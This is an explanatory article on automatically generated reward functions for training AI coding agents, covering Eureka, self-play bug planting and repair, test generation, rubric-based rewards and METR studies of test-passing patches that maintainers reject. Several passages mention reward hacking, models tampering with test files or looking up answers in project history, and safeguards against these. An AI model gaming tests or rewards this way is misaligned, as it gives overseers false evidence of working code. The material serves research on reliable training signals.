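# Automatic generation of reward functions for open-ended tasks such as software engineering

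## What a reward function is and why software engineering lacks one

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system tries something, a rule called the reward function scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the reward function leaves out some quality of the work, training does not specifically encourage that quality and may well sacrifice it for a higher score.

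Researchers call the system being trained the policy because, formally, it is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The policy acts in an environment, which consists of a task, the allowed actions and a grader. The grader assigns the reward and can be a test suite, another program, an AI model or a person. If π is the policy, τ is the record of one attempt and R is the reward function, the goal of training is to find the π that maximizes the average of R(τ).

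Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people about this kind of training for the research group Epoch AI, describe how it works for language models. The model might get a code repository with a bug in it, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. It makes several attempts, and the grader runs the tests on each. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. One common family of algorithms subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score. Before any rescaling, each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, and the update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two successes. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. This is the problem with sparse reward, which arrives rarely, often only once at the end of a long task. Some interviewees would use a task only if at least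 one in every 64 or 128 attempts succeeded.

Fixing a bug that has a good test suite is a checkable task because a program can grade the result right or wrong reliably and with little effort. But someone still has to build the grader. The interviewees mostly put the price of a task, including its grader, at $200 to $2,000, which is one reason to automate that work.

### Tasks that come without a score

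Rewards are easy to define for games, since an Atari game has a score and a StarCraft II match has a winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is an early paper that contrasts games with work like software engineering or running a business. These tasks have no built-in numerical reward. The objective is whatever the person who wants the work done intends, and that person usually has only an implicit grasp of it. Software engineering is in this sense an open-ended task, one with many acceptable results and no complete written test of success.

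In one sense, every task has a reward function. Leike and colleagues consider the set of all behaviours that the user would be happy with. If that set is not empty, we can define a reward that is positive when the system's behaviour falls inside it and zero otherwise. A policy that maximises this reward behaves well by construction. A reward function for good engineering therefore exists in principle, but nobody has a version that a computer can evaluate soon enough to use in training.

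Safety researchers were already calling this the reward engineering problem in the mid-2010s, and they saw three main ways to solve it. One is direct supervision, in which a capable evaluator scores what the system did. The standard worry is that the system has information about its own work that the evaluator lacks. For example, a system asked to draw an original picture might copy an existing one with small changes. Even an evaluator smarter than the system can miss this, because the system only has to look at one picture to copy it, while the evaluator would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying.

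Imitation avoids scoring by training the system to produce behaviour that looks like an expert's. It fails when the expert is more skilled than the learner. For example, an expert who stacks blocks quickly might have the tower fall one time in a hundred, while a clumsy learner who copies that speed might have it fall every time. The learner should stack slowly, but it can't learn this by imitation because the expert never does it.

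The remaining route is to watch the expert and infer what reward the expert seems to be maximising. But if the expert always builds perfect towers, observers can't learn whether a short stable tower is better than a tall shaky one, and engineering consists largely of choosing between imperfect options. Training against an inferred reward function also has all the problems of direct supervision, because the function is just another evaluator.

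Leike and colleagues proposed training a neural network, called a reward model, to stand in for the human evaluator. People give feedback on the system's behaviour, the reward model learns to predict how good they would find a result, and the policy trains against those predictions. The plan assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. They said that unaided people would fail at evaluation in some domains, including very technical ones, very complex ones, and ones with delayed effects, such as the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. They proposed that agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones, but left open whether the agents' mistakes would accumulate. They also considered reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as possibly the greatest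 weakness of the approach.

### What tests leave out

Software is easier to evaluate than ecosystems because code can be run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026) surveys more than 50 research papers and sorts their rewards into three families: results from tools such as compilers and test suites, similarity to a known good answer, and scores from learned evaluators. All three are measurable proxies for what people want from software, which is correctness, security, efficiency and readability together. These goals compete, and a program can pass every test but have a security hole, or behave perfectly but be unreadable.

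To measure how much tests miss, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that is graded by running tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged). Some rejections were about style and project standards, but others were for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the reported problem.

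METR warns against reading this as a limit on what AI can do, since the agents had one try and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The share has probably changed since, but that hardly matters for the reward question. A grader that gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests would have given the same reward to the changes the maintainers wanted and the ones they rejected. OpenAI points out that tests may also reject valid solutions that work differently from the original, because developers write the tests in a real code submission to check that one submission.

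Tests seem worst at capturing maintainability, because it concerns changes nobody has made yet. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, as *SWE-CI* (2026) summarises it, defines maintainability as the degree to which people can modify software effectively without introducing defects or degrading its quality. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written code with an AI agent's rewrite of the same functionality. They kept only cases where both versions passed the existing tests, then gave an agent the same follow-on task on each version. The success rate was usually lower on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Among the 454 cases where the two versions led to different outcomes, the human version did better in 64.3%.

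Standard maintainability metrics, such as the number of separate paths through a function, mostly failed to explain the difference. Small differences in input validation and error handling explained it better. Anyone writing a maintainability reward by hand would quite likely have used the standard metrics.

There is good evidence on the other side. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran agents through 100 sequences of three successive changes. Agents did 5.6 points worse on later tasks when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers'. But the disadvantage disappeared in cases where the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task was not already solved (the estimate was +2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1). This suggests that a thorough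 enough test suite would catch most of what makes the next change harder.

The two results may be compatible. The changes in Pan and colleagues' sequences are small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, while Patel and colleagues saw one of their largest drops on a benchmark of longer edits across several files. Both studies also stop after one or two later changes, and in both an AI agent, rather than a person, has to work with the code. They therefore provide little evidence about problems that take a year to appear.

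### A cache in a web shop

A developer might add a cache to an online shop to store the results of slow computations so that the program can reuse them. *Satisfying Increasing Performance Requirements with Caching at the Application Level* (Mertz, Nunes and colleagues, 2020) describes almost exactly this case. When a customer searches for a product, the program looks for a stored result under a text key built from the query. If it finds none, it queries the database and stores the answer for 30 seconds. When somebody updates a product, the program deletes all the stored searches so that customers do not see old data.

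The tests pass the same day. Response time improves that week, perhaps by a lot. Mertz and colleagues cite speed-ups of 1.04 to 12.93 times for caches that one analysis tool recommended. The problems come later. Caching code is typically mixed in with the shop's own code, and tools for reorganising code usually do not track the text keys. The settings have to be adjusted as traffic changes. Developers also have to track which changes make stored data outdated, as *A Qualitative Study of Application-level Caching* (2020) found across ten web applications.

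So suppose that after a year a second developer raises the 30 seconds to an hour, because longer storage means more reuse. Six months after that, a third adds a nightly import of supplier prices that writes straight to the database and never clears the cache. Customers now see yesterday's prices for up to an hour. Fixing it takes weeks, because by then a dozen parts of the program depend on the cache. (The eighteen months are invented for the example. The mechanisms are the ones in the literature.)

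An outcome reward for the first developer's change is based on how things turned out, so it is positive after a week and possibly negative after eighteen months. A process reward gives credit for steps that look sound at the time, such as measuring which queries are slow before caching them, or writing down the rule for clearing the cache. It is available immediately, but its quality depends on someone's judgment of which steps are sound.

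### Four meanings of "automatic generation"

People use "automatic reward generation" to mean at least four different tasks. Each is harder than the last because it removes something that a person used to supply.

The easiest case is writing reward code when a success measure is given, meaning an external score for comparing candidate reward functions. A reward function is still useful here because the measure is often too sparse to learn from. A robot has either opened the drawer or it hasn't, but a reward for moving the hand towards the handle lets it learn before it first succeeds. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems of this kind. Text2Reward has a language model write Python reward functions from a goal in plain words, with human feedback, and later work adds an evolutionary search over candidates. The model can be wrong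 many times, because the measure exposes the bad candidates. For the shop, the measure could be response time on a recording of real traffic, and the machine might write a reward that favors reusing results and penalizes memory use, though this would cover only the first week's speed.

The next step is writing tests for a stated task, where a person describes what the program should do and the machine has to work out the correct behaviour in particular cases. *HarnessLLM* (2025) reports that language models still struggle with this when the code is complex. It trains a model to write tests by rewarding tests that distinguish correct programs from buggy ones. *Code-A1* (2026) sets two models against each other. One is rewarded for code that passes both new tests and tests that earlier attempts failed, and the other for valid tests that expose new defects. In the shop, a machine could turn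 "a search after a price change must return the new price" into tests for every way the program can currently change a price. These tests would catch some stale data on the first day, but they would miss any caused by the supplier import, which does not exist yet.

A language model can also grade another system's work itself, in which case it is called a model judge. It sometimes uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria to check one by one. A model judge is the easiest of the four to set up, since it can take a single prompt, but it is harder to get right than test-writing because running the code no longer shows whether the grade was correct. In the developer's change, a judge could detect that the search function now mixes shop logic with key-building and that every future price update will have to clear the cache, and give the change a lower grade. That grade would be a forecast of the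 trouble the tangled code causes eighteen months later, and training on it would rely on the forecast being right.

Choosing the objective is the hardest job, and the other three begin only after someone has done it. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes a system that starts from a broad goal, such as a new antibiotic that is potent, safe and possible to synthesise. The system proposes measurable objectives, writes code to score them, searches for candidates that score well, and revises the objectives based on the results. *Habitats* (2026), which treats specifying the reward as the bottleneck in open-ended domains, evolves a population of reward functions. One language model selects which functions to alter and how, and a second writes the code. It was tested on a card game sandbox and three simulated control problems, which are very different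 from the work of a software company. For the shop, this kind of automation would have to determine how much a faster page now is worth against a month of somebody's work next year, or whether to skip the cache and repair the slow database query.

People disagree about whether machines can write reward functions for real engineering. Some think a good enough model could, because it would foresee that a cache will serve stale prices, or could at least write the checks that would reveal them. Others think machines cannot, because nobody knows the objective. If it were easy to write down, they argue, engineers would have done so already and would be using it to manage their projects. A third group thinks machines don't need to write such rewards because skill carries over. In their view, a system that has fixed enough checkable bugs, including bugs caused by other people's caches, will build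 a decent cache even if nobody has ever scored one.

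## Rewards that machines write as programs and tests

The clearest evidence that a machine can write reward functions comes from simulated robots. A reward function for a robot is usually a short program that combines quantities like speed and the distance from a fingertip to an object, and people find these programs hard to get right. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by trial and error and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. The paper's system, also called Eureka, has a language model do the trial and error instead. The model was GPT-4, so the result is old, but later systems still either copy the design or deliberately depart from it.

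### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka starts with the source code of the simulated environment (minus any reward code), a sentence describing the task, and a success measure that scores a finished policy. For 20 of its 29 tasks, the success measure is 1 if the robot did the job and 0 if it didn't.

In Eureka, GPT-4 reads the source code, which shows what variables a reward could use, and writes 16 reward programs. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains a separate policy on each working program and scores each policy with the success measure. It then adds the best program and a summary of how training went to the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. The search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran it five times per task, for a total of 400 reward programs per task. This was practical because the simulator is very fast.

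The training summary matters a lot because it shows GPT-4 which parts of a reward may need fixing. Each reward program has to report its components separately, for example a bonus for speed and a penalty for jerky movement, and the summary lists how each component changed as the policy learned. If a penalty's value never changes, the policy probably isn't learning from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the success scores, the average normalised result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs, with revision in between, also did better than 32 programs written at once.

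Eureka looks for the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R, and F is the success measure. R itself does not have to look sensible. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the ones experts had written, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively with the experts' rewards but produced much better policies.

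Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat expert-written rewards on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it equals the share of tasks on which Eureka matched or exceeded the experts (all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other). The comparison was still a hard one for Eureka, because the researchers who designed the tasks had written the expert rewards and tuned the training settings to suit them. Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen continuously, which Ma and colleagues say nobody had managed with hand-written rewards.

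In another experiment, Eureka started its search from the expert's reward, and the result beat both that reward and the one Eureka had written from scratch. The researchers suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. If so, Eureka automates the part people do worst, while people still specify what they want.

### Where the success measure comes from

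Ma and colleagues took their success measures from the benchmarks, and they note that many open-ended tasks may not have such a measure. One of their experiments shows that a measure can also be slightly wrong. The measure for a simulated humanoid was forward speed. When they reran Eureka with a person's written comments on the robot's running instead of the automatic summary, the resulting robot was slower (5.58 against 7.53) but ran more steadily, and 15 of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it.

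In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) object that Eureka faces a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", since anyone who could design a good success measure could arguably design a good reward just as easily. This objection seems too strong for opening a drawer, where success is easy to check and only the reward is hard to write, but it is more convincing for driving well, which is one of the tasks they study. REvolve uses human judgments as the success measure. Evaluators watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better one. The system converts their choices into scores with the Elo formula used for chess ratings, and GPT-4 then modifies or combines the rewards that scored well.

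*ROSETTA* also relies on people, who say in their own words how they want a robot to behave. Language models turn each preference into a reward program with several stages. Across 116 preferences, the robots succeeded 87% of the time on average, and human satisfaction was 86%.

This approach is hard to apply to software because the search needs a new judgment for every candidate. A driving clip lasts half a minute, but an equivalent record for the web shop's cache would have to cover eighteen months of maintenance.

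Other researchers have tried to get the measure from recordings of experts. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model looks through the recordings and marks the states in which the expert has finished the task. It then writes reward programs, and the success measure for a program r is

f(r) = (average of r over finished states) − (average of r over all other states).

The language model revises each program using the states that the program got wrong. A policy then trains on rewards from the best program, the language model labels the new states the policy reached, and the search continues with the extra data, which may include examples of reward hacking. Sapora and colleagues tested this method on maze games and on operating an Android phone. It requires a recognisable finished state, which is a limitation for software design because an online shop with a badly designed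 cache looks as finished on the first day as one with a good cache.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes the system that goes furthest towards removing human input. The system takes a description of the robot and a one-sentence objective. After it trains policies on its candidate rewards, a language model defines a measure of success and writes code to compute it and rank the candidates. The system repeats this to build three independent rankers, which choose the best candidate by majority vote. On five control tasks, the best of its ten runs was comparable to or better than the best of ten runs of Eureka, even though Eureka used measures written by people. It clearly outperformed Eureka on a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet.

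But the average run did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks (as did the average run of Eureka), so somebody has to pick out the good runs. Cardenoso and Caarls did this with measures they had written themselves, such as average forward speed. The measure was also almost explicit in objectives like "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible", which is not true of a software objective like "Keep this codebase easy to change".

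A theorem about reward shaping shows precisely how little a generated reward may contribute to the definition of success. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, the language model writes a function Φ that estimates how far along the task is. At each step, the policy receives

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

plus a bonus if the next state meets the success condition. Here γ is a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If we add up the discounted Φ terms over an attempt of T steps, everything in the middle cancels, leaving γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first state is the same whatever the policy does, and γᵀ shrinks towards zero in a long attempt. A badly written Φ can therefore slow learning down, but it can't change which policy is best. This is a useful safety property, and the method works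 well: on some long robot tasks it reached nearly 100% success where the baselines stayed below 15%. But the success condition alone determines what counts as best, and the language model did not write it.

All of these skills are also fairly small. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) rates model-written rewards as weak on long tasks because each reward teaches one low-level skill, and weak on safety because of reward hacking.

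### Using tests as the measure for code

Programmers have an advantage over roboticists because they already write success measures for their own use. Masud and colleagues recommend choosing among execution results, similarity to a known answer and learned evaluators based on what can be checked reliably. If compilers and tests are available, their results should be the main reward. Similarity scores and learned evaluators can help when code rarely passes, or replace execution results when there is nothing to run.

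Some systems that repair security holes have no test for the hole, so they reward patches that resemble a reference patch. But a patch can share nearly all its text with a secure one and still be insecure.

Adding a similarity reward to a test reward can rank a failing patch above a correct one. Suppose a reward gives 0.3 for passing the tests plus 0.7 times the similarity to the reference. A near-copy of the reference that fails the tests, with a similarity of 0.9, scores 0.63. A correct but different patch, with a similarity of 0.1, scores 0.37. Masud and colleagues recommend counting secondary rewards only after the tests pass. Sums with fixed weights are still common, and none of the surveyed systems searches for the best available trade-offs between competing goals.

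If running the code is the first check, then generating rewards for software mostly means generating tasks that come with tests. This is a different problem from the one Eureka solved. The reward is just whether every test passes, and the effort goes into producing enough tasks where passing is good evidence that the solution is correct.

### Mining and planting bugs

In public code repositories, developers who fix a bug often add tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A program can restore the repository to just before the fix and give an agent the task of making those tests pass without breaking the others. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several collections of such tasks. SWE-Gym has about 2,400, curated by hand from 11 Python projects. SWE-rebench automates the extraction and has more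 than 21,000. R2E-Gym has over 8,000, and its tests and problem descriptions are generated automatically, so it can use code changes without a bug report.

Mining is limited to bugs that somebody has already fixed. SWE-smith avoids this limit by planting new bugs automatically, and has produced 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. The simplest way to plant a bug is a mechanical edit, such as changing "less than" to "greater than" in a comparison, but a language model can also rewrite a function to be subtly wrong. BugPilot has agents add a feature and keeps the cases where they accidentally break existing tests, which produces more natural bugs.

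*Socratic-SWE* (2026) points out that good training tasks are still scarce, and that these pipelines don't account for what the agent has already experienced. An agent that always fixes flipped-comparison bugs gets the same reward on every attempt, so it learns nothing from more of them.

### Self-play on code

Wei and colleagues deal with this by having one model create the bugs and fix them. They give it a repository with the dependencies installed but no information about how to run the tests. In one role, the model explores the repository, works out how to run the tests, and plants a bug, and in the other it repairs the bug. Training updates the model on both roles together.

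The bug-planting role has to produce several files, including a change that breaks the code, a change that removes or weakens tests so that the remaining suite no longer catches the bug, a script that runs the tests, and a program that reads the results. Weakening the tests imitates how real bugs escape notice. The repairing role then sees the broken code and the reverse of the test-weakening change, which shows the missing tests. These tests are its only description of the problem.

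Automatic checks throw out bad tasks. The tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is added. Weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. Another check restores the changed files one at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass, to ensure that every changed file contributes to the bug. Before grading a repair, the system restores the original test files in case the model has tampered with them. It also deletes the project's history, where the model could look up the answer.

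The repair reward is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for planting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the task fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s for anything in between

The planter gets a reward of 0.775 if one repair attempt in eight succeeds, 0.1 if half succeed, and −0.575 if seven in eight succeed. The formula therefore favours bugs that the model can fix only occasionally. A failed repair can also become the starting point for a new task, because it leaves the code with errors that the model itself made.

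Self-play raised an open 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a version trained on the same repositories with human-written bug reports and ready-made tests. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, and the model never saw such descriptions during self-play, so what it learned carried over to a new task format.

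In the supporting experiments, the carefully designed reward for planting bugs surprisingly made little difference. A planter that got +1 for any valid task and −1 otherwise did almost as well, perhaps because a success rate from a handful of attempts is too noisy to learn from. The planter's instructions mattered more, since the model made only trivial one-line changes when the prompt simply asked for bugs. It did better when told to delete substantial pieces of code, and better still when it also undid selected changes from the project's history. Training the model only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than training it to both plant and repair them. So having varied tasks that keep changing seems to have mattered more than the exact reward.

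Wei and colleagues present this as a first step towards systems that learn without human-curated data. The method removes the need for bug reports and instructions for running tests. But its checks require every test file to exist in the original repository, so in practice it still measures success by the developers' own tests and assumes that the original code was right. In the web shop, the model could delete the line that clears the cache after a price change and then learn to put it back, but only if someone had written a test for stale prices, and it would not learn whether the shop should have had a cache.

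### Patches that pass the tests and get rejected

*SWE-growth* (2026), which presents a newer self-play system for software repair, warns that passing tests does not guarantee a correct or secure patch, and that people must review the system's repairs before deployment. The first warning is also the main objection to test-based rewards in general. If tests miss much of what makes a patch good, generating more tasks with the same kind of tests will not fix the problem.

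METR has measured the problem twice. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR ran AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). When METR reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand, none was ready to merge. The code often did its main job but lacked its own tests, broke formatting rules or was generally poor in quality.

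In the larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers rejected about half of the passing patches. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that the share of patches maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. The tasks were much easier than those in the earlier study, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500.

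The tests rarely rejected valid patches. For 27 of the issues, maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid one for only one issue. This fits the benchmark's history, since people had screened it for tests that reject good solutions but hadn't screened it in the same way for tests that accept bad ones.

METR found only weak evidence that the gap is widening. The rate at which maintainers would merge patches rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if we count only models that were the best available when they came out. Comparing individual models is more informative. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The next step, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mostly improved code quality. So models can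 get better at things these tests don't measure, although the study doesn't show what caused the improvement.

One response would be to drop the tests and train on maintainers' decisions. The trouble is that merging is also a poor success measure, and it errs in both directions. Of 306 rejected AI fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 17.3% had simply gone inactive, and another 5.9% had lost out to some other change. Reviewers also care who wrote the code. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% were willing to accept human-written test additions that had passed the automated checks without asking for more explanation, but only 61.5% said so for AI-written ones. The drop was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. (METR's review was blind, so this can't explain its result.)

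Maintainers also accept changes they perhaps shouldn't. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI refactorings studied, and that many of the merged ones added new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags likely errors and bad style. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 merged fixes that AI agents had written to improve speed. Only 18 clearly helped, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse.

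### Whether better tests would close the gap

Defenders of generated rewards can reply that all this is an argument for better tests. A more thorough test suite could catch the patches that METR's maintainers rejected for functional faults, and a formatting checker could catch some of the style problems. Pan and colleagues' results on later maintenance also support this reply.

There is good evidence that machines can write tests about as well as people do. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) compares tests written by Claude with two collections of human-written tests. It uses four methods, including undoing past changes to check whether the tests detect it, and mutation testing, which makes small edits to the code and counts how many the tests detect. Claude's tests were broadly comparable to the human ones on all four. Earlier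 studies reached more pessimistic conclusions, but they mostly measured whether the generated tests compiled and passed, which is weak evidence of whether they find bugs.

Models can also be trained directly to write tests, as in HarnessLLM and Code-A1. Masud and colleagues describe similar systems, UTRL and CURE. OpenAI says that flaws in existing tests have recently become easier to detect.

Still, machines would have to write considerably better tests than developers usually do, because the patches that METR's maintainers rejected had passed human-written tests. There is less evidence that machines can do this than that they can match human tests.

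Agents often test their work poorly when nobody insists on good tests. *Merged, Not Measured* examined the tests submitted with agents' merged speed improvements and found that in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. Only about one fix in nine included any performance test.

This failure is easy to prevent, though. A training pipeline can run each new test on the old code and discard any test that passes, roughly as the self-play checks already do with planted bugs. Those 17 cases are therefore better evidence of how current agents behave than of what automatic test generation could achieve.

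A test that measures the wrong thing is harder to filter out. About a third of the performance tests and benchmarks in *Merged, Not Measured* used a toy workload. For the web shop, a test that searches for the same product a thousand times would make almost any cache look excellent, because every search after the first would reuse the stored answer. The test would fail without the cache and pass with it, so the filter would keep it. But if real customers mostly search for different things, the cache would hardly help them. Rejecting that test requires data on the shop's traffic, which running the code in the repository can't provide.

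Tests also do little to catch the code quality problems that METR recorded, such as code that is needlessly long or ignores a project's conventions, because such code can still behave correctly. A person, or a model with a rubric, has to read the code to find these problems.

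## Rewards from rubrics and model judges

The easiest way to have a model judge code is to ask it for a score out of ten. This gives a reward for any task, including those without tests, but nobody can see what the score was based on, and the judge may give a high score to a patch that only looks professional. A rubric breaks the judgment into narrower questions. The case for generated rewards depends heavily on rubrics, because a language model can both write the questions and answer them.

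### Training on rubric scores

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model this way on questions in medicine and science. They first had a stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) write a separate rubric for each question. They gave it the question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge without specialist knowledge could check it. Each was also labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

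One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric rates using the right formula and recommending about 150 as essential, and explaining why the first dose is partial as important. The model that wrote this rubric could take the right dose from the reference answer instead of having to work it out.

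To turn the rubric into a reward, let wⱼ be the weight of criterion j, and let cⱼ be 1 if the answer y to question x meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With k criteria, the reward is

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Dividing the score by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, which makes rewards from long and short rubrics comparable. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

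They also tried a version without the formula. The judge sees the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but it is harder to find out why an answer scored badly.

Gunjal and colleagues note that an ordinary right-or-wrong reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. If k = 1, the weight is 1, and c₁ is "all the tests pass", the formula gives the same reward that the self-play and bug-mining systems use, apart from the choice of 0 or −1 for failure. A developer who moves to rubrics can therefore keep the tests as one criterion.

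The trained model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and learned from about 20,000 questions in each field. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the main baseline, it gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method, the single overall mark, beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench (clinical conversations with physicians' grading criteria) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions). A second baseline, in which the judge marked each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, came much closer to the best rubric method. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did poorly because it missed what each question required.

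The 7% gain on multiple-choice questions is probably better evidence than the 31% gain on HealthBench, because the multiple-choice questions have right answers. HealthBench uses rubrics, as the training did, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to give answers that this judge scores highly. Neither result is about software, and Gunjal and colleagues say they have not tested tool use or other agent tasks.

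### Weights for the caching change

Suppose a rubric for the web shop's cache gives 5 points if hidden tests pass, 3 if the patch duplicates no logic, and 2 if it documents how the cache works. Patches A and B both document the cache well. Patch A passes the tests but contains three copies of the code that builds the text keys, so it scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Patch B builds the keys in one place but fails a hidden test, so it scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Training on these two attempts would make the model write more patches like A.

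Now swap the first two weights.

| Weights (tests, no duplication, documentation) | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3, 5, 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The patches and the judge's answers have not changed, but training now favours B. Both patches have documentation, so their order depends only on whether passing the tests has more weight than avoiding duplication.

Most engineers would reject the second set of weights, and Masud and colleagues' rule of counting secondary rewards only after the tests pass would give B nothing. But the weights still matter when two patches both pass. Suppose one avoids duplication but has no documentation, so it scores 0.8 under the original weights, and the other has documentation but duplicates code, so it scores 0.7. Swapping the 3 and the 2 reverses their order. To choose between these weights, somebody has to know whether duplicated code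 will cause the shop more trouble over the next eighteen months than missing documentation will. People disagree about that judgement, and expressing it as weights in a rubric does not settle it.

Weights may matter less than this in practice. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their medical rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on a HealthBench subset, against 37.2% with the labels. This may be because criteria drawn from a single good answer are compatible, so a model can improve on all of them together. Weights should matter more when meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet, which is common in software design.

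A weighted sum also treats the criteria as independent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, points out that criteria often depend on one another, and that a plain sum then gives undeserved credit. For example, a clear note on when the shop clears its cache is worth very little if the code does something else, but it still earns its 2 points.

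### Rubrics for software agents

Rewards based only on test results don't depend on how well the agent worked along the way. An agent that tries to open files that don't exist, breaks something and then fixes it gets the same reward as one that goes straight to the problem, if both pass the tests. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric to score the agent's steps.

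At each step, the agent proposes several possible actions, and a judge scores them on four criteria: following a recommended workflow that includes running tests and reproducing the bug, gaining useful information, planning from what the agent has already learned, and avoiding errors. The agent takes the highest-scoring action. When it finishes, the system runs the tests and keeps the attempt as training data only if they pass. The judge's scores serve as a process reward, and the final tests serve as an outcome reward that filters the attempts. Huang and colleagues use this method to select examples for the model to imitate and leave its use in reinforcement learning to future work.

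They trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 attempts. Before this training, it solved 28.0% of the bugs in SWE-benchVerified. It solved 36.6% after training on attempts that only had to pass the tests, and 42.6% after training on attempts where the judge had also chosen among five actions at every step. The second version also made avoidable errors on fewer tasks (27.8% against 32.7%) and took about three fewer turns per task.

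This system automates only the scoring. People wrote the four criteria and gave them equal weight, and Huang and colleagues call rubric design "largely manual". The judge also had access to the developers' correct patch, which makes the six-point gain hard to interpret. A judge with the patch will give higher scores to actions that open the file that has to change, whatever the criteria are. The comparison with test-only filtering added the rubric and the correct patch together, so it can't separate their effects. The criteria also don't cover the finished code, so they would help an agent work efficiently when writing the cache but wouldn't help it make the cache maintainable.

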